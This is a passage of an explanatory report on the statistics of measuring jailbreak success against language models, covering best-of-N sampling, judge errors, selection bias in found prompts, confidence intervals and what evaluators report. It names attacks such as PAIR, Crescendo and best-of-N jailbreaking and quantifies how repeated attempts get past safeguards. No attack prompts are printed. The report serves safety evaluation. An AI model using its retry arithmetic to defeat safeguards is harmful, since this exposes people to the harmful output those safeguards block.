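Larsen calls the share of items with mixed labels the flip rate. Over 20 runs per request, combining all four temperatures, it ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B. The judge could also choose "partial compliance", so some of these flips were between a refusal and a heavily qualified answer, with no full success.

The flips were concentrated in certain requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests received the same label all 20 times. Another 17.7% received mixed labels, but at least 16 of the 20 runs agreed. The remaining 14.3% were less consistent. This group included 89.3% of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, but none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but a test set with more copyright requests would have had a higher flip rate.

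Like the range, the flip rate grows with the number of runs. An item with a success probability of 5% has a 14% chance of mixed labels over three runs and a 40% chance over ten. An evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating how often two runs of the same item disagree. For an item with s successes in n runs, the share of pairs that disagree is

2s(n − s) / [n(n − 1)]

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, the measure's expected value is 2p(1 − p) for any number of runs, so averages over items are comparable between studies with three runs and studies with ten.

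### Estimating one item's success probability

The most direct measure for a single item is the share of its runs that succeed, with an interval to show the precision of the estimate. If the runs are independent and have the same success probability p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published an interval based on this distribution in 1934. Its lower end is the value of p that gives a 2.5% chance of at least as many successes as were observed, and its upper end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that many. For example, if three out of three runs succeed, the lower end is the solution of p³ = 0.025, which is about 29%.

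| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

Three runs give very little information about a single prompt. One that succeeded all three times could easily fail on half of its future runs. Even after 100 failures in a row, a prompt's success probability could still be 3.6%, and at that rate the next 100 runs would almost certainly include a success.

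The interval applies to repeated runs of one item. An evaluator who pools 150 items with three runs each does not have 450 independent trials, because runs of the same item tend to agree. Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is similar but usually somewhat narrower, and count every combination of prompt and seed as a separate trial. They report 1,000 prompts and five seeds in their appendix, or 5,000 trials, but refer to a test set of ten prompts in their main text, which would make 50 trials. At a success rate near 50%, the margin would be about 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 trials and 13 points with 50. Even the 13-point margin would be too small if results for the same prompt tended to agree across seeds.

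*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied the binomial approach to about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. The prompts were not attacks, and a failure was any response that the judge did not consider safe and coherent. Four models answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Broadwater cautions that runs on the same server may not be fully independent, which would make binomial intervals too narrow.

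For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the repeated tests than in a standard test with three runs per prompt. Some drop was inevitable, because more runs give each prompt more chances to fail. A prompt that fails on 2% of its runs has a 94% chance of no failures in three runs but only a 13% chance in 100. The average failure rate per run doesn't have this bias, so it is better for comparing tests that use different numbers of runs per prompt.

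### Three totals that share one name

Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for at least three different totals. For one item with independent runs, they are:

| Total | Formula | p = 0.5, k = 10 | p = 0.05, k = 10 | p = 0.95, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success per run | p | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Success in at least one of k runs | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.9% | 40.1% | almost 100% |
| Success in all k runs | pᵏ | 0.1% | almost 0% | 59.9% |

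A prompt that works half the time therefore has a success rate of 50%, 99.9% or 0.1%, depending on the definition.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) describes a published comparison that mixed two of these totals. One attack had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the 89%, a scoring model picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, so the figure was close to an at-least-one total. The 31% came from a single response per request. If every response had a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

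The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tests two attacks, Rewriting and DeepInception, on the small open model Vicuna-7B. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with only one. When each had at most five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and Rewriting on 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced Rewriting from five separate searches to one.

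### Why the spread across items matters

For a whole set of items, the average success per run does not determine the other two totals. They also depend on how success probability varies from item to item. Three invented attacks, each with an average of 50%, show how large the effect is over ten runs:

| Success probabilities of the items | Average per run | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
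| All 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Half the items 0%, half 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As the number of runs grows, the at-least-one total approaches the share of items that can ever succeed, and the all-runs total approaches the share that always succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues measured this effect on two versions of Llama 2. They used 100 harmful requests and 49 decoding configurations, which are combinations of temperature and other sampling settings. For each request they collected 49 responses under every configuration, or 240,100 responses per model. The average success rate per run stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of 49 runs rose steadily with temperature.

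The distribution of success probabilities explains the difference. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The average success rate is 20%, and 20% of the requests succeed at least once in 49 runs. If instead 16 always succeed and the other 84 each have a 5% chance per run, the average is still about 20%, but about 93% of the requests will succeed at least once. An earlier study concluded that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable, but Chouldechova and colleagues attribute most of that effect to counting the best of many samples.

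Researchers can describe the whole distribution with two numbers. The beta-binomial model assumes that the items' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that each item's runs are independent. The mean success probability is α / (α + β). When both parameters are small, most items are close to 0% or 100%, and when both are large, most items are close to the mean. The probability of s successes in n runs of a randomly chosen item is

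[n! / (s!(n − s)!)] × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The evaluator chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The totals then follow:

at least one success in k runs = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

success in all k runs = B(α + k, β) / B(α, β)

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this model to predict what an attacker could achieve with many more attempts than an evaluator can practically make. It tested three attacks on two target models, with two judges and 159 harmful requests. Each attempt could draw a new attack prompt as well as a new response, so the success probability here applies to a request and an attack method rather than to one fixed prompt.

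They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests with at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, and by about six points at most. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate p directly into 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, was off by an average of 12.04 points. The paper reports slightly different averages elsewhere.

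The simpler method fails because it assumes that any request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed. A request with a 0.5% success probability has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99.3% chance of at least one in 1,000. The beta-binomial model accounts for such requests by estimating how many have small success probabilities.

In the model, the share of requests with no success after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N to the power −α. If α is 0.4 and 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, about 16% will still have no success after 1,000. Almost none would remain if all requests had the same success probability, so differences between requests considerably slow the rise in the share that have succeeded.

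These differences can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the ADV-LLM attack did better than random text changes on a single attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 75% of requests, and the random changes on 93%.

The beta distribution is still an assumption. It gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that every request will eventually succeed if the attacker keeps trying. The tests support predictions ten times beyond the data, but they don't show whether some requests would fail forever. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values describe one combination of requests, attack, target and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

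### How judge errors grow with repetition

A judge's mistakes affect the three totals in different ways. For average success per run, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to pass failures from one model and to miss successes from the other. An evaluator who has estimated t and f by checking a sample by hand can correct the rate, since a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

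When a request counts as a success if at least one run succeeds, the judge's false positives accumulate across runs. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, it would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts and 63% after 100, even if every attempt failed. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge instead repeated the same mistake on a few requests, fewer requests would be miscounted.

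Nguyen and colleagues also show how much the choice of judge matters in practice. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each at temperature 0.8, without any attack wording. The share of requests with at least one success depended on the check:

| Check | Requests with at least one success in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
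| Qwen3-30B with a written rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual inspection | about 42% |

The 100% means only that every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

The 50% is the share of requests that succeeded at least once, not the share of responses that were harmful. The average success rate per run could be anywhere from 0.5% (25 out of 5,000), if each of the 25 successful requests succeeded only once, to 50%, if they succeeded every time. The low end is much more likely. When the researchers ran each request once on the same model, none of the 50 succeeded under any of the three automated checks, which gives an upper limit of about 7% for the success rate per run.

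If the judge's mistakes were independent, a false-pass rate of only 0.7% could produce the whole 50%. The manual inspection suggests that this did not happen, because its results largely matched the model judge's verdicts on which requests had succeeded. But the inspection relied on one author's subjective judgment, and nobody had measured the judge's accuracy in this setting. Repetition probably produced real successes, but their exact number is uncertain.

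The main problem with requiring success in all runs is that it misses some successes. A response that the judge labels harmful 95% of the time will receive ten harmful verdicts in a row only about 60% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues measured this effect on five open models by requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one. The success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. For an attack called PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%.

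They present this as evidence that published success rates are inflated, but it is weaker evidence about the attacks themselves. The drop disappears at judge temperature zero, so they attribute all of it to the judge. If the test had also sampled new responses from the target, the success rate should have kept falling even with a perfectly consistent judge. The drop therefore doesn't show how often the same prompt would succeed again.

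The judge's temperature made an even larger difference for the Crescendo attack. When a success required ten harmful verdicts, the success rate was 86% at judge temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. An evaluator studying the target's consistency should therefore keep the judge's temperature at 0 and sample a new response for every run. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but its errors won't look like instability in the attack.

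The definition of success can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. Broadwater compared average failure rates at temperature zero for Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or failure to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

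Gemma had the higher rate each time, but the gap varied more than fourfold. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures under the broadest definition were incoherent outputs, which may matter to a customer but are no use to an attacker.

### Why lucky prompts do worse when someone runs them again

Researchers often search through many candidate prompts and keep those that succeed. Some of these prompts succeeded by luck, so on average the collection will do worse when someone runs it again.

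Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 prompts once each and keeps the ones that succeed. Unknown to the researcher, 100 of the prompts have an 80% chance of success and the other 900 have a 5% chance. On average, 80 prompts from the first group and 45 from the second will succeed, so the researcher keeps 125. The success rate of these 125 on the first test is 100% by construction. When the researcher runs them again, the expected number of successes is 80 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.05, or about 66. The expected success rate is therefore only 53%, even though neither the prompts nor the model has changed.

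The selection still helped, because 53% is far above the 12.5% average for all 1,000 prompts. Requiring a second success would remove most of the prompts that succeeded by luck and raise the average success probability to 77%.

The beta-binomial model gives the size of the effect. An item that succeeds in all s of its runs has an expected success probability of (α + s) / (α + β + s). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average item has a success probability of 9%. Items with one success in one run average 26%, and items with ten successes in ten runs average 72%.

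*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reran prompts that had already produced a harmful response, 100 times each at temperature 1. On average, text prompts succeeded again on only 30% of runs, prompts containing images on 25% and audio prompts on 15%. For text, the average ranged from 14.9% on Gemini Pro to 46.0% on Claude Sonnet. The exact rates may not apply to current models, but the cause of the drop is statistical and should affect any similar search.

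Selection probably had a strong effect in this study, because the search could try up to 10,000 versions of each text request. With that many attempts, even very unreliable prompts have a good chance of producing a first success. Some of the original successes may also have been judging errors, which a new run would be unlikely to repeat. At temperature zero, most prompts consistently succeeded or consistently failed, so the average does not show the two separate groups, as with output lengths that have two peaks.

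One remedy is to require more successes before keeping a prompt. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row during the search instead of one, the share of prompts that later passed a ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. But the stricter search takes more runs, and even the prompts that pass it will have been slightly lucky on average. Evaluators should therefore calculate a prompt's success rate only from new runs made after it was selected, which give an unbiased estimate however the search was done.

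### When one success is enough

A prompt that succeeds on only 5% of its runs can still be a threat if the attacker can retry freely. It needs 20 attempts on average to succeed, and 59 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that such an attacker does not need a reliable prompt. Feng and colleagues likewise consider success in at least one of many attempts a more faithful measure of real risk than success on a single attempt.

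This argument is strong when one success does all the damage, as when someone wants a dangerous piece of information. It is weaker if the provider blocks accounts after repeated attempts, or if the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but useless one. It hardly applies when the attack has only one chance, such as hidden instructions on a web page that an AI agent reads once. There, the average success per run is the right total.

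When an attack should count as successful if any run succeeds, a fair comparison gives unmodified requests the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 160 plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 attacks on this model, the best reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and such a high temperature may produce strange responses that a judge misreads. Still, repetition may explain much of the success credited to clever prompts.

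A provider can also use the average success rate per run to estimate how many harmful responses its model will produce, by multiplying that rate by the number of requests. Broadwater calculates that Gemma, at its rate of 5.4%, would produce 5,361 harmful responses per 100,000 requests like those tested.

Developers who test a fix with a known attack prompt need one that succeeds on nearly every run. If a prompt succeeds on only 30% of runs, a single refusal after the fix is very weak evidence that it worked, because the model would refuse 70% of the time without the fix. Ten refusals in a row would be much stronger evidence, since an unchanged model would produce them only about 3% of the time.

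## How many runs and prompts are enough, and what should be reported?

An evaluator who can collect 300 responses could run 300 prompts once each or 100 prompts three times each. The better choice depends on how much results vary between prompts and how much they vary between runs of the same prompt.

Suppose an evaluator runs m items K times each and averages all the outcomes. If the items are independent draws from a larger set of possible prompts, and each item's runs are independent too, the variance of the average is

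V/m + W/(mK)

Here V is the between-item variance, or how much the items' true averages differ. W is the within-item variance, the average variance among runs of the same item. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Miller (2024) set out this split for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding runs per item shrinks only the second.

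In an invented example, V = 0.06 and W = 0.15. For success-or-failure labels, V + W always equals P(1 − P), where P is the average success per run, so the sum of 0.21 fits an attack that succeeds on 30% of runs.

| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.046 | ±9.0 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.033 | ±6.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.027 | ±5.4 |
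| 100 | Unlimited | – | 0.024 | ±4.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.026 | ±5.2 |

With 100 items, the standard error never falls below 0.024, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds. Running 300 items once each gives a slightly more precise average than running 100 items ten times each, and it takes 300 responses instead of 1,000.

This comparison assumes that the evaluator wants to know about attack prompts in general. A developer may care only about how a model responds to 100 particular prompts, for instance because they are already circulating. The V/m term then disappears, and the standard error is 0.022 with three runs per item and 0.012 with ten. *New Report*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of its February 2026 publication, makes the same distinction for ordinary tests, using "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions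 and "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a more precise average, unless the lower temperature is what the evaluator wants to study. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At temperature 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes zero, so W falls to zero but V triples to 1/4. The total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so a single-run test is no more precise at temperature zero, and extra runs no longer help.

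### What single runs cannot show

Running each of many items once gives the most precise average, but it can't measure stability. With one run per item, the evaluator sees only the total variance, which is 0.21 in the example. Splitting that variance into V and W requires at least two runs per item.

NIST gives an example of two tests with similar average scores but different variance components. A group of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. NIST separated the two kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw. Mixed models can give narrower confidence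 intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions.

A simpler calculation is enough for planning. Suppose an evaluator runs a pilot with 50 items and three runs of each, and gets these results:

| Successes in three runs | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |

If p is the share of an item's runs that succeeded, the item's estimated variance is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). This is 1/3 for each of the 23 items with mixed labels and zero for the others, so W is about 0.153. The 50 success rates have a sample variance of 0.110, but part of that is chance variation between runs. Subtracting W/K, or 0.051, gives an estimated V of 0.059.

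Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.02, which is precise enough for choosing the size of the main test. For output lengths, W is the average of the items' sample variances, and the evaluator estimates V in the same way. A negative estimate of V means the pilot showed no sign of real differences between items.

### How much repetition helps in practice

Programming tests provide the best measurements of these components so far. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, each with two versions of the instructions. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 15,840 runs. The automatic judge on the website LeetCode decided whether each program passed.

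They measured how much repetition could reduce variance with a "variance ceiling", 1 + W/V, which is the variance of a single-run average divided by the variance that would remain after unlimited runs of the same items. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that would benefit most.

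Repetition helped so little because most results did not change between runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. With five runs per problem, variation between runs accounted for a median of only 6.4% of the remaining variance in a model's score.

These figures probably understate how much repetition can help in attack tests. The researchers mostly used a temperature of 0.3, and they caution that W would be larger at the higher temperatures common in other studies. They also note that the ceiling would be higher on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. Their problems were all programming tasks, and they were the most recent ones on the website, not a random sample.

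In the invented attack example, the ceiling is 3.5, and unlimited runs would narrow the interval by nearly half. In the beta-binomial model described earlier, the ceiling is α + β + 1, which is 5.4 for the values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation (0.4 and 4). Both figures come from assumed values, so an evaluator should run a pilot on the attack being tested.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of a common mistake, treating all runs as independent trials. In the invented example with 100 prompts and three runs each, this gives a standard error of 0.026, as if the evaluator had tested 300 different prompts. The correct standard error is 0.033 for conclusions about prompts in general and 0.022 for conclusions about only those 100 prompts.

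On the programming problems, the mistaken intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, the data could not show which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

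### When prompts cost more than runs

The advice to run many prompts once assumes that new prompts are cheap, and some attack methods need a long search to produce each one. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs per item as

√[(W / V) × (cost of a new item / cost of one run)]

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that the PAIR attack can need 60 responses each from the target, the judge and a third model for every prompt. Producing an item therefore takes up to 180 responses, while running it once takes two, one from the target and one from the judge. If every response uses the same amount of compute, producing an item uses as much as 90 runs. With W/V = 2.5, as in the invented attack example, the best number of runs per item is 15. With the ratio of 0.28 from the programming tests, it is five.

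The exact number of runs per item matters little, provided it isn't far too low. In the attack example, spending the same budget on five runs per item instead of 15 would widen the confidence interval by about 8%. A single run per item would widen it by about 61%, because nearly all the money would be spent on finding prompts.

### Prompts that share a template

The variance formula also assumes that the items are independent, which attack prompts often aren't. An evaluator may insert many harmful requests into the same template, and a template that works well on one request will probably work well on others. Beyer and colleagues note that widely used sets of test requests are themselves highly repetitive in structure.

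Suppose the 100 items consist of ten templates with ten requests each, and half of the between-item variance of 0.06 comes from differences between templates. With three runs per item, the variance of the average is

0.03/10 + 0.03/100 + 0.15/300 = 0.0038

The standard error is 0.062, almost twice the 0.033 for independent items. Increasing the number of runs from three to ten lowers it only to 0.059. Using 50 templates with two requests each would lower it to 0.037 without extra runs.

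This effect varies widely in real tests. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error. On another reading test, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it increased the standard error by only 10%.

A bootstrap can account for shared templates if the evaluator resamples whole templates, keeping all their items and runs together. This doesn't work when all the prompts come from a single source, such as the one trained generator that Liu and colleagues used for each attack setting.

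Ten templates would also be too few for a reliable interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that intervals for small tests are usually far too narrow when they rely on the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average of many independent results as normally distributed. The paper's full title puts the threshold at "a few hundred" data points. As an extreme example, if 20 items all succeed on their only run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 83% to 100%.

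### Choosing the size of the main test

To estimate an average with a 95% margin of d, an evaluator needs about

m = 1.96² × (V + W/K) / d²

items. With the values from the invented example, a margin of five percentage points requires:

| Runs per item | Items needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 323 |
| 3 | 170 | 510 |
| 10 | 116 | 1,160 |
| Unlimited | 93 | – |

An evaluator with only 80 prompts can't reach this margin by adding runs. Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies test as few as 40.

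Comparing two attacks takes more data, because both averages are uncertain. If the attacks start from the same harmful requests, the evaluator should calculate the difference for each request, and Miller gives a formula for this design. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of requests is

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / d²

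where W₁ and W₂ are the within-item variances of the two attacks. D is the variance, across requests, of the difference between the attacks' true success probabilities. If both attacks have V = 0.06 and the correlation between their success probabilities is 0.5, D is also 0.06. These are the numbers of requests needed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, with W = 0.15 for both attacks:

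| Runs per item | Same requests for both attacks | Different requests for each attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 330 |
| 3 | 126 | 173 |
| 10 | 71 | 118 |

Detecting a difference of five points would take four times as many requests. With 100 shared requests and one run of each, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

The same approach can work for a difference in spread, such as a gap between two relative error bounds, but the evaluator has to bootstrap the pilot data to estimate the standard error. If that estimate is four percentage points with 50 items per attack, it should fall to about two with 200.

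### Ruling out a rare failure

Developers often want to show that an attack almost never gets past a model's safeguards. If none of n independent runs does so, the 95% upper limit on the probability of such a failure is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the probability at which n runs in a row without a failure would have only a 5% chance.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
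| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Three refusals in a row are therefore compatible with a prompt that works on more than half of its runs. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. For 100 runs it is 3.0%, lower than the 3.6% in the earlier table of Clopper–Pearson intervals because this one-sided limit puts the whole 5% error at the upper end.

For a claim about many prompts, it matters how the evaluator divides the runs among prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts always get through and the rest never do. Running 300 prompts once each has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through, while running 100 prompts three times each has only a 63% chance. If every prompt instead had a 1% chance of getting through on each run, both designs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one success. When 100 prompts are tested and none ever gets through, the safe choice for n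 is therefore 100, however many times each prompt was run.

### When to stop adding runs

The evaluator should choose the stopping rule before seeing the results. If someone runs a prompt until it first succeeds and then divides that one success by the number of runs, a prompt that succeeds 5% of the time will appear, on average, to succeed 16% of the time. Checking a comparison after every batch and stopping as soon as it becomes statistically significant also raises the false alarm rate above the intended 5%.

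A rule based on precision is much safer. When the goal is to estimate an average, running the same items again helps little once W/K is far smaller than V. In the invented attack example, ten runs per item bring the standard error within 12% of its lowest possible value.

Arthur added runs until the correlation described earlier was stable. It counted as stable when the middle 95% of its values across random subsets of the runs spanned less than 0.03 and adding one more run changed their average by less than 0.01. Those thresholds suit a correlation, so an evaluator who measures success rates or token counts would need different ones.

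Any precision rule also needs a maximum number of runs, because some results won't reach the required precision in a reasonable number. To support a claim that failures are rare, the evaluator should fix the sample size n in advance and report every failure, including those from the pilot.

### What to report

The table below is a complete report for an invented evaluation. It records both a success label and an output length for every run.

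| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Example-Chat 8B, weights of 3 March 2026, 16-bit precision, on the evaluator's own server |
| System prompt and chat template | The developer's defaults, with the full text in the released files |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, no restriction on which tokens the model can draw, new seed for every run |
| Token limit | 4,096 |
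| Items | 180 prompts with no shared templates, final before the first counted run |
| Runs | 5 per item, 900 in total |
| Judge | Example-Judge, temperature 0; in a hand-checked sample, it recognised 52 of 60 successes and wrongly passed 4 of 140 failures |
| Meaning of ± | Half the width of a 95% confidence interval for an average, from a bootstrap over items |
| Average success per run | 30.0% ±4.4 percentage points |
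| Success in at least one of 5 runs | 65% of items (117 of 180) |
| Items with mixed labels | 61% (109 of 180) |
| Variance components of success | Between items 0.06, within items 0.15 |
| Average output length | 560 ±63 tokens |
| Absolute spread in length | Pooled within-item standard deviation 620 tokens; mean half-range over 5 runs 590 tokens |
| Relative spread in length | 111% of the mean (standard deviation); 105% (half-range) |
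| Limit-hit rate | 0.4% (4 of 900 runs) |
| Released data | Item, seed, length, reason for stopping and label for each of the 900 runs |

The estimate of average length is fairly precise, although individual runs vary widely because most are short refusals and the rest are long answers. A paper that used ± to show this spread would report 560 ± 620.

According to a conference checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should avoid symmetric error bars like this one, which extend to impossible values. They should also state which sources of variation the bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Including these details in every paper would clear up most of the confusion over the half-ranges in the study by Liu and colleagues.

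The rows about the model and its settings matter because small technical choices can change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable configurations. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) but was 47% without one. This rate counts a request as a success if the attack worked at any point in its search. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but removing the system prompt had a large enough effect that a report should state whether one was used.

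Readers can use the judge's row to correct the headline figure. With the error rates in the hand-checked sample, a measured success rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 32%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack method.

They also recommend checking that the requests are really harmful. One published set included ten requests about political activities that were meant to violate OpenAI's usage policy, but they judged that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. If a model answers the other nine, the resulting high attack success rate is weak evidence that it is unsafe.

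Releasing the result of every run is the most useful step, because it lets readers calculate whichever measure they need, such as a standard deviation instead of a half-range, and combine runs from two studies. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct a published comparison because the original researchers hadn't recorded enough detail, so they had to run new experiments for their own case study. The evaluator can release lengths and labels without publishing the attack prompts or any harmful responses.

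### Official guidance and current practice

Official guidance now covers many of these points for ordinary tests, but much less for attacks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a test covers. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers presented findings on the reliability of AI agents that they considered directly relevant to the draft.

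NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when choosing how many items and trials to run, and to check automatic judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

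The document excludes "red-team testing", its term for adversarial tests of a system's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Its advice on items, trials and judges also applies to attacks, but it doesn't explain how to report an attack's stability. NAAIMES also points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity.

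Published evaluations have often not followed even the basic advice. In 2024, Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote that the industry habitually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. He named Meta's Llama 3 report as a recent exception because it included confidence intervals, but he thought some of them were too narrow because they didn't account for questions that shared a passage. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 ICLR abstract, describes evaluations that still treat language models as if they always gave the same output for the same prompt.

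Beyer and colleagues found in 2025 that attack studies also rarely reported uncertainty, even though a success rate of 50% on 150 prompts has a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%. They re-examined a 2024 study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI that used both public test sets and large internal ones. Some of the study's key results would have been statistically inconclusive with the public sets alone.
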